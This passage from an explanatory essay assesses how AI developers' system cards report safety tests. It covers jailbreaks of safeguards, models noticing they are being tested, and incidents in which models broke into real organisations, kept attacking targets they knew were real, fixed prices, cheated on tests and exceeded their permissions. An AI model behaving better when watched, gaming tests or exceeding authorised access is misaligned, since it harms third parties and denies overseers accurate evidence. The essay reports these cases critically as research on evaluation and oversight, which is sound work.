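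Fable 5 scored 96 percent with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its chat website, claude.ai, which is better than the 85 percent for Opus 4.8. "Largely dealt with" therefore describes the website well, but it applies to products that other companies build on the model only if those companies write similar instructions. Even on the website, the new prompt did less to stop the model from validating self-harm as a way of coping.

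Simula also criticises a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without the user being told. This criticism seems to refer to the card's first version. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed its safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models, and such requests now go to an Opus model. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and it credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about comparisons with competitors' models and about test questions in its training data.

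To catch misleading passages before publication, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model replied that the chapter was fair, with some reservations. For example, the chapter did not explain that staff had expected some of the regressions to result from decisions they made to improve the model in other ways.

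Anthropic printed this reply and commented that its tone was slightly more positive than the model's own list of possible concerns seemed to justify. This suggests that the model, like the people whose work it was checking, wrote a summary that was more reassuring than its notes. Anthropic did not print the list beside the reply, so readers can't compare the two themselves.

### Narrow tests and convenient thresholds

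An accurate test result can support a narrower conclusion than the one a developer draws from it. In the executive summary, Anthropic says the evidence suggests that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The largest figure behind this claim comes from a public competition in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all forbidden tasks, in about 100,000 attempts. But the contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They also could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it, as real attackers might.

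The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's actual safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about hacking. About two days later, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. The institute warned that these times do not show how strong the safeguards are compared with others it has tested.

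These results are compatible with "extremely difficult" if the phrase refers to unlocking everything at once, but hard to reconcile with it if the phrase refers to getting any forbidden answer. Anthropic lists the limits of the competition and prints the institute's findings, but the sentence in the summary doesn't specify the kind of failure.

The conclusion also depends on the choice of threshold. Anthropic has two tiers for models that could run online influence campaigns. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps, and the second if it can run a whole campaign with less than 10 percent human oversight. A version of Mythos 5 trained not to refuse met 67.1 percent of the success criteria in a simulated voter-suppression campaign and 46.8 percent in a campaign to inflame social divisions. Anthropic concludes that the model has not reached the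 second tier, but does not say in the same passage whether it has reached the first. The company rates the risk as low because the normal version refused such tasks almost immediately.

A developer can also change a threshold. Suppose it has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of dangerous tasks. Its next model completes 55 percent, and the developer raises the threshold to 60 percent because the tasks turned out to be easier than it had intended. It can then truthfully report the score and say that the model is below the threshold. The change may be justified, but a reader who doesn't know about it will think that the model was below the original threshold.

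More complete reporting would not settle whether a score is good enough. Reuel and colleagues deliberately do not judge this in *Evaluation Cards*, because the answer depends on the use and the jurisdiction. If a chatbot responds appropriately in 96 percent of long conversations about self-harm, it responds badly in one of every 25. That might be tolerable for a coding assistant that rarely has such conversations, but not for a crisis service.

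### From the tested model to the one people use

Readers can apply a test result to a product only if they know the developer tested that product. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines OpenAI's card for GPT-5, one of the most extensively documented systems in its sample. The card gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for model families. Customers use dated versions, such as one from August 7, 2025, and the card does not specify which of these OpenAI tested.

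The instructions and filters around a model can matter as much as the model version. Fable 5 scored 58 percent on long conversations about self-harm without the claude.ai system prompt and 96 percent with it. Anthropic says it updates these prompts and filters on a different schedule from its models, and describes its Fable 5 results as a snapshot from early June.

### Why good behaviour in tests may not carry over

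Even a test of the right version with the right settings can differ from real use because the model may notice that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that notices might behave better than usual. This wouldn't require a secret plan, since the model might have learned in training to take extra care in such situations.

Suppose a developer runs a model through 1,000 scenarios. The model identifies 800 of them as tests and misbehaves in 0.5 percent of those, or 4 cases. It treats the other 200 as real and misbehaves in 5 percent, or 10 cases. The developer correctly reports an overall rate of 1.4 percent, but the rate in real use would be 5 percent if the model always treated the situation as real.

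The developer might exclude the scenarios in which the model said it suspected a test. If the model voiced its suspicion in 200 of the 800 scenarios it recognised, and misbehaved in one of those 200, the developer would be left with 13 cases in the remaining 800 scenarios, or 1.6 percent. This correction barely helps, because the model recognised 600 of the remaining scenarios as tests without saying so. OpenAI made a correction of this kind when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, so unspoken awareness may still have affected its result.

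Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses, told Anthropic that Fable 5 was the only model in its competition to start fixing prices with rivals. The model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then did it. It also reasoned that it could avoid paying a customer because the customer was part of the simulation. The model might not treat real customers that way, but this would reassure a developer only if the model can reliably tell what is real.

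### How the 2026 cards measure awareness

Anthropic measured Mythos 5's awareness of being tested in several ways. It counted how often the model mentioned being tested without being asked, which Anthropic considers an underestimate. It also asked the model after each conversation how likely it was that the conversation had been a test, which may produce an overestimate because the question raises the suspicion.

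Two other methods examined the model's internal activity. Probes measured how closely the activity resembled patterns that appear when the model reads text about being tested or monitored. A natural language autoencoder turned the activity into written descriptions, which a grader could check for signs of awareness.

The probes, the written descriptions and the follow-up question all showed high rates of awareness across the automated behavioural audit. Scenarios based on real sessions with Anthropic's coding tool aroused the least suspicion. Their probe results were about the same as those for real work, but the other two methods still showed a difference. The three methods agreed only weakly on which conversations aroused suspicion. Anthropic says the methods may measure different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy or flawed.

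The UK AI Security Institute's results also depended on the method. When the institute gave Mythos 5 tasks from scratch, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. But when the institute showed it pairs of real records and artificial copies and asked which was which, it was right 84 percent of the time. Mythos Preview was right 72 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. The institute said it could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests represented behaviour in real use.

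Anthropic then checked whether the model's awareness of being tested was hiding bad behaviour. It weakened three of the internal patterns linked to this awareness and reran 200 scenarios in which the model often mentioned being tested. Weakening one of the three reduced those mentions and increased misbehaviour. The model became more willing to accept authorisation it couldn't verify and to bypass approval steps, though it still rarely sought power or tried to preserve itself. However, weakening unrelated patterns sometimes changed overall misbehaviour by a similar amount, so part of the increase may have been a general effect of interfering with the model.

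Anthropic concludes that awareness probably isn't masking "egregious" misalignment in the kinds of settings it tests. The experiment offers some support for this, but the researchers can only suppress the forms of awareness they have found.

The executive summary candidly calls rates of awareness and reasoning about being graded "significant, and not always verbalized". But according to the list of key findings, the model "almost never" explicitly voices its reasoning about being graded. A reader of the summary would think that the model's written reasoning reveals much more than it does.

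Anthropic also argues that earlier models have behaved in real use broadly as it expected from its tests. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from outside testing. But a track record includes only the failures that somebody has found. When Anthropic published the card on June 9, it didn't know that at least one of its models had already broken into a real organisation's systems.

### What developers had published before things went wrong

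In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), six of these runs led to break-ins at three real organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner.

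Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. The rate among runs in which a model found a way onto the internet could be much higher, because the models could do no harm in the others. The three models also behaved differently. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, persuaded itself that it was not, and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model also broke into a company's system but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

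Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false instructions make this plausible for much of what happened, though less so for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that when models recognised a system as real and kept going, they assumed it was part of the challenge, but it reports that reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain that case.

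OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face earlier in July. OpenAI says that the models were taking part in cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published two days before the attack began, rated Sol as "High" for cybersecurity capability, but the internal model had no card. OpenAI (2026) later added that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in breaking into Hugging Face.

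In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which millions of people were using, and the model began flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and acknowledged that its checks before release had not included specific tests for sycophancy.

| Model | What it did | What the developer had published | How the publication compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | Flattered users excessively | A 2024 card for an earlier version | Silent |
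| Claude Opus 4.7 | Kept attacking a target it had recognised as real | A remark in the Mythos 5 card that recent Claude models occasionally act recklessly to complete a task | Accurate but incomplete |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software | The same warning, with examples of the model exceeding its permissions, and a "very low" rating for alignment risk | Accurate about the tendency, incomplete about the harm it could do |
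| Anthropic's research model | Broke into a company's system, then stopped | No card, because the model was unreleased | Silent |
| OpenAI's research model | Led the attack on Hugging Face | No card, because the model was unreleased | Silent |

None of these publications was plainly wrong. The cards mostly failed because they didn't cover the model or the situation in which the harm occurred, so more accurate benchmark scores would not have helped. Four of the five models caused harm inside a developer's own tests with safeguards off or reduced, and two of them were unreleased.

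Readers of some earlier warnings could have expected trouble of this general kind, but could not have known when it would come or how serious it would be. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic described the model probing the limits of its test environments and interpreting permissions too generously. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors that reflected a standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models". METR had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests, and it later concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored.

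### A release that OpenAI's own tests stopped

Developers' tests sometimes lead to costly decisions. Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

OpenAI gave up a product launch, which is better evidence of sincerity than a favourable sentence in a card. The decision also shows that evaluation awareness had not made the tests useless, since the model misbehaved in them often enough to worry the company. But the decision came after the attack on Hugging Face and a series of other incidents, when another failure would have been unusually damaging. OpenAI might have weighed the same results differently a year earlier.

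A decision not to release a model isn't always evidence of this kind. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. But a company could hold back a model because of its cost or because a better one is nearly ready.

Anthropic's July disclosure is also evidence of honesty. The company searched its own records after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins, so it could probably have kept quiet for some time. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and will allow its employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

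### What an incident can show about a "low" rating

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" in August because it had become less certain. It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

A "very low" rating for the risk of catastrophic harm can be consistent with the reported incidents, because none of them was a catastrophe. Suppose a reader is 80 percent confident that the rating is right, and that the chance of a limited incident during a year of testing is 30 percent if it is right and 60 percent if it is wrong. After an incident, the reader's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 67 percent. The reader should be more worried than before but still think that "very low" is probably right.

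With the same figures, a second independent incident would reduce the reader's confidence to 50 percent and a third to 33 percent. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July shared a cause, the mistaken internet access, so they should count for less than three independent ones. The later incident at the UK AI Security Institute had a different cause and deserves more weight. But Anthropic didn't attach a probability to its rating, so no number of limited incidents could strictly prove it wrong.

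The table can't show how often developers' assessments fail, because it includes only cases where something went wrong. It leaves out models that behaved as their cards predicted, which don't make the news, and failures that nobody has discovered. Five models are also too few to compare one developer with another. A fairer study would choose a set of cards before knowing the outcomes, list the claims in each about how the model would behave, and check a year later which had proved true.

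## Whether better records can replace outside checks

Comparing a card with what happened a year later requires knowing exactly which claims the developer made, which version of the model it tested and what the tests recorded. A developer can keep and publish much of this information without involving outsiders. Outside checks are expensive and hard to arrange, so better records would be an attractive substitute if they caught the same mistakes.

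### A checklist for reporting tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 questions in six groups:

| Subject | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
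| Threat | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would rule it in or out, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, who or what marked them, and how the developer checked the marking |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the methods for getting the model's best performance |
| Performance | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
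| Baseline | How human experts did, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions, the time allowed for interpreting results, and any disagreements |

Some of these details could help an attacker. A developer may leave them out of the public report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Even this standard for self-reporting therefore relies on outsiders for the most sensitive details.

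McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the conclusions. A developer could satisfy every STREAM item by fully describing a test that was far too easy.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. Some of the 28 questions are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic markers, so the comparison covers 23.

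No report came close to meeting all the criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. A report that combined the best practice from all three would have at least partly met 16 of the 23. For a virology test, for example, only Google gave confidence intervals, but it was also the only one to leave out human scores.

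None of the developers met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of how they had elicited the model's best performance, and no concrete description of what results would have changed their conclusion. Anthropic described one private test only as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps of making them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one question with the pathogen's name removed, which would reveal little to an attacker and keep the rest of the test secret.

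Omissions like these can change what a result seems to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model.

In a clearer example, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, using a format with one correct choice per question. The equal scores suggested no progress in a dangerous skill, but when SecureBio, which created the test, asked both models to pick every correct choice, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but to question the result, a reader would have needed to know that a harder format existed and that the easier one might hide an improvement.

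All three people who wrote the comparison also helped write STREAM. They acknowledge that others might score the reports differently, but they let each company's safety team object before settling the scores. They recommended repeating the exercise for later models, but no comparable scoring of the 2026 cards appears to have been published, so the results describe only the spring of 2025.

### Recording how an evaluation was done

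Readers also need to know who ran a test and under what conditions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose recording who the assessors were, what they assessed and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Assessors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each of these points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. The reports scored lowest on how the assessors were chosen and paid (0.15) and on access and resources (0.35).

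Seven of the 20 reports came from outside assessors (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes). They averaged about 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the developers' reports, but all seven scored zero for reporting how the assessors were chosen and paid. Readers need that information at least as much for an outside assessment as for a developer's own, because the assessor's independence is the main reason to trust an outside assessment.

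An audit card would have exposed those gaps, but it can't show that anybody did the work well. Staufer and colleagues would give a report full marks for review if it said that nobody had reviewed it and explained why.

### Checking sentences against their sources

A developer can use software to check whether its own documents support what it has written. In *Auto-BenchmarkCard*, Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues describe a program that drafts descriptions of benchmarks and then checks them. They say the same design could work for other kinds of documentation.

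A draft system card might contain the sentence "The model refused 92 percent of harmful requests in English and Spanish." The program would use a language model to split it into statements that can each be true or false, such as "The model refused 92 percent of harmful requests in Spanish." It would then search the source documents for relevant passages, by keyword and by meaning, and have a language model rank them.

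A tool called FactReasoner would compare each statement with the most relevant passages and score it from 0 (the sources contradict it) to 1 (the sources support it). If the developer's results covered only English, the statement about Spanish should score around 0.5, because the sources neither support nor contradict it. The program flags low-scoring statements, and either a language model rewrites that part of the draft from the relevant passages or a person corrects it.

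A checker like this might have caught the mismatched alignment risk ratings in the Fable 5 card. It would probably have missed MCGenie's mistake about Whisper large-v3, because the paper the card cited gave the same figure.

The program can't detect a false source because it measures only whether the draft agrees with the material it came from. If a misconfigured test produces a score of 92 percent and the developer copies that number into its card, the statement will still score close to 1.

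A true statement can also mislead by leaving something out. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark mainly in English and Spanish, with a few questions on Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass the check. Anthropic's understatement of how much more often Mythos 5 continued sabotage would probably pass too. The paper doesn't report how often the scores are right, so a developer would have to test the checker before relying on it.

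### Requiring a quotation for every "yes"

Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) used a stricter rule in *ES-Trace*, which examines what publishers disclose about 26 models that write code. They covered 20 topics, including consent, workers' pay and energy use. For each document and topic, a language model answered five increasingly demanding questions, from whether the document mentions the topic to whether it gives something a reader can verify, such as a figure or a link. The language model had to quote a passage for every "yes".

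Software confirmed that all 2,589 quotations appeared in the source text. The 1,293 quotations that supported answers to the three hardest questions went through four more checks, which ruled out, for example, passages from instructions for users and claims of verifiable evidence that contained nothing to verify. These checks changed only 6 of the 1,447 scores.

The other scores could still be wrong, because confirming that a quotation exists is much easier than deciding what it proves. Two researchers scored a sample of 230 items whose scores the automatic checks had not changed, without seeing the model's answers. From this, Xu and colleagues estimate that the model gives the same score as a person 76 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement reflects how hard the task is, since the two researchers agreed with each other on only 79 percent of the 80 items they both scored.

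A real quotation can also be about the wrong model. ES-Trace gave StarCoder2-15B full marks for disclosing its carbon emissions, but the paper linked from the model's card gives figures only for two smaller versions, with an estimate for the 15B model promised for later. The cards for Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeQwen1.5 link to repositories that have since been renamed and now describe Qwen3. Removing mistakes like these barely changed the study's averages, but a reader looking up one particular model's emissions would have got the wrong answer.

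When Xu and colleagues followed the links in a card, the share of topics with no evidence fell from 55 to 34 percent. Some claims that look unsupported therefore have evidence in another document, and linking each claim directly to its evidence would save readers the search.

### Records that a developer could keep

A claim register would provide those links. It is a list of the factual sentences in a card, with the test run behind each one. It would work best alongside several other records:

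| Record | Mistake it can expose | Mistake it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Claim register | A sentence with no result behind it | A result from a badly designed test |
| Identifier for the tested checkpoint | A score that belongs to another version | Different filters or instructions around the same model |
| Registration before the test | A moved threshold or a missing planned test | A plan that was too easy from the start |
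| Complete transcripts | A marking error or a wrongly excluded run | Runs that nobody recorded |
| "Not tested" entries | Silence that readers take for a good result | A danger that nobody considered |
| Dated correction log | A quiet change to a published figure | An error that nobody has noticed |

Identifiers matter because developers test many versions of a model. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says many of its results on dangerous capabilities come from whichever version scored highest. This is a cautious way to estimate what the model could do, but readers can't tell whether two scores describe the same version unless each score comes with a version identifier.

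When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, it recorded several of the other details a reader would need. It said it used two pre-release checkpoints from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with biological content filtering switched off. A register should also give the versions of the grader and the test questions, because OpenAI warns that changes to these are among the reasons not to compare scores across its system cards.

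Registering tests in advance guards against choosing the most flattering result afterwards. If a new model is no safer than the old one, and each of 20 independent tests has a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A developer that published only a test that did would mislead readers, even if the score was accurate. If it had registered all 20, readers could ask about the other 19.

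Reed and colleagues want developers to register the results that would make them raise their estimate of the risk. They don't think these thresholds need to be binding, because a developer may have good reasons to change them as evidence comes in. Publishing the original threshold would still let readers see any change. But a developer could try a test privately, see that the model passes, and only then register the test.

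A note that something was not tested is the simplest of these records. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of test results that developers would publish with each model. The summary lists the languages developers tested, so that readers don't mistake a claim to support a language for evidence that the model works well in it. The paper's sample card for OLMo 2 lists only English.

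Dhar and colleagues leave the choice of tests to developers, who report whatever they have run, because a long list of compulsory tests would discourage small teams. The OLMo 2 card gives one safety score, 80.6, for six datasets combined, so a reader can't see whether the model did badly on one of them. Dhar and colleagues also warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a rule by disclosing incomplete or selectively positive information.

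### One entry in a claim register

Suppose a developer plans to write that its new coding agent "deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 percent of sessions". The invented entry for that sentence might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Measured score |
| Model | Checkpoint 7f3a, the planned release version, with its normal instructions and filters |
| Registration | March 2, with a plan to drop the claim if the rate reached 1 percent |
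| Test run | Run 118, March 7, with 2,040 simulated sessions |
| Excluded | 40 sessions in which the harness crashed |
| Result | 9 unauthorised deletions in 2,000 sessions, or 0.45 percent (95 percent interval about 0.2 to 0.9) |
| Marking | File logs identified every deletion, and two employees judged whether the user had allowed it |
| Transcripts | All 2,040, including the crashed sessions |
| Not tested | Sessions longer than an hour |
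| Reviewer | An employee who did not work on the test |
| Corrections | None |

The reviewer starts with the sentence and follows the entry to run 118. The count of nine is right and the interval's upper bound is below 1 percent, so an automatic claim checker would approve the sentence.

The reviewer then reads the 40 excluded transcripts and finds that 12 of the sessions crashed because the agent had deleted, without permission, a file that the harness needed. With all 40 sessions included, there are 21 deletions in 2,040 sessions, or 1.03 percent. Under the registered plan, the developer has to drop the claim. It could instead write that the agent deleted files without permission in about 1 percent of simulated sessions lasting up to an hour.

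Most of the records contributed to this result. The reviewer needed the crashed transcripts to find the 12 deletions, and without the registered threshold the developer might have argued that 1.03 percent was close enough. But the reviewer works for the developer and could have approved the original sentence to avoid delaying the launch. The entry also doesn't show whether the developer ran a tougher version of the test in February, disliked the result and left it out of the register.

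### What correction logs have shown

Developers already publish correction logs, and some of the corrections depended on records they had kept. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved the software it uses to detect cheating on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The software found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. Anthropic marked them wrong without repeating the test, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic rejected nine more answers, which lowered the score from 74.72 to 74.01 percent.

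For both models, it rechecked only the best-scoring setup with a single agent, so scores at other settings may still include answers the new software would reject.

The logs are detailed enough for a reader to check the arithmetic. Rejecting nine answers lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by 0.71 points, so each question is worth about 0.08. In a version of the test where several agents worked together, the software flagged 11 answers, and five were still correct after Anthropic blocked the leaks and repeated those questions. Losing the other six should have lowered the score by about 0.47 points, but it fell by 0.55, from 82.62 to 82.07, which is closer to seven questions. The discrepancy is tiny and may have an innocent explanation, but a reader could not have found it if Anthropic had simply replaced the old score.

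A short log is harder to interpret. Anthropic's log for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one entry, which corrects an author's name in a footnote. This could mean that the card had few errors or that few people looked for them.

Developers may also look harder for mistakes that hurt them. In *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, Schmalbach describes how Anthropic replaced a BrowseComp chart after launching Claude Sonnet 5. The first chart made the model look weak beside Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that this chart used a simpler method that underestimated Sonnet 5. The new chart followed Anthropic's standard method and was more flattering. The explanation may well be right, and the BrowseComp corrections to the 4.6 models show that Anthropic has also looked for errors that raised its scores.

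### Tests that outsiders can replay

Readers of a register or a log still have to trust that the developer tested the model it named and kept every transcript. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposes a way to reduce the need for that trust. Tang notes that a product called "Model 4.5" may run a different model tomorrow than it does today, and that outsiders can't confirm that a published transcript is complete.

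Tang proposes that developers publish a hash with the name of each deployed version. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. Developers would also run the model so that the same input always gives the same output, which would let others repeat a test exactly.

The developer would run the tests for its system card inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which software it ran. This would produce a record of the inputs and complete transcripts that the developer could not alter. The developer would also place a copy of the model in escrow and commit in advance to the conditions for releasing it, for example once public models were at least as dangerous. After the release, anyone could check the hash and replay the tests. Until then, cryptographic proofs could show that the model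 had produced particular outputs without revealing its weights.

Evaluators have already tried something close to the protected test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted questions and the model's weights went into a protected environment run by Google. The weights and the questions stayed confidential, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results.

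The complete scheme would make it much harder to test one model and release another, or to edit a transcript afterwards. But the hash would have to cover more than the weights, or Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would share one despite their different safeguards. The public might also have to wait years to replay a test, and by then few people would be using the model. Tang's post is a brief outline and does not estimate the costs.

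A protected record also covers only the tests that someone chose to include. In the Gemini trial, an outside organisation chose the questions and graded the answers, so the technology made the outside check easier but did not replace it.

### What the developer still controls

Dhar and colleagues make the best case for relying on developers' own reports. Developers already run most of the necessary tests and can publish the results on the day of release, so readers don't have to wait for an auditor. With good records, developers could also catch many of the mistakes in recent cards, such as wrong settings, miscopied judgements and scores from the wrong version. Someone has to compare each claim with the evidence to find these mistakes, but that person doesn't need to be independent.

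Records can't supply a test that nobody at the company thought of. NPR notes that outside evaluators can find new ways to probe a model. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. The institute could not properly test that version. A perfect record of OpenAI's checks would show what OpenAI's testers had tried, but not whether the institute's experts could have found another jailbreak.

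A developer can keep accurate records of some tests and leave others out. Numbering every test before it starts would help, because a missing number would show that a result had disappeared. But this would not reveal a test that was never numbered. Finding one might require access to the company's computing records or conversations with its staff.

Outside assessors need good records too. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research and three other assessors work with its internal evidence. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish findings based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. Apollo could establish more of them independently if the relevant decisions and test runs were on record.

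A register would also let an assessor learn more in a short visit. Without one, the assessor might spend most of the visit working out which test each sentence in the card came from. If a card has 100 registered claims and five are false, an assessor who thoroughly checks 20 at random has a 68 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. But a random sample of the register can't include a test that the developer never entered.
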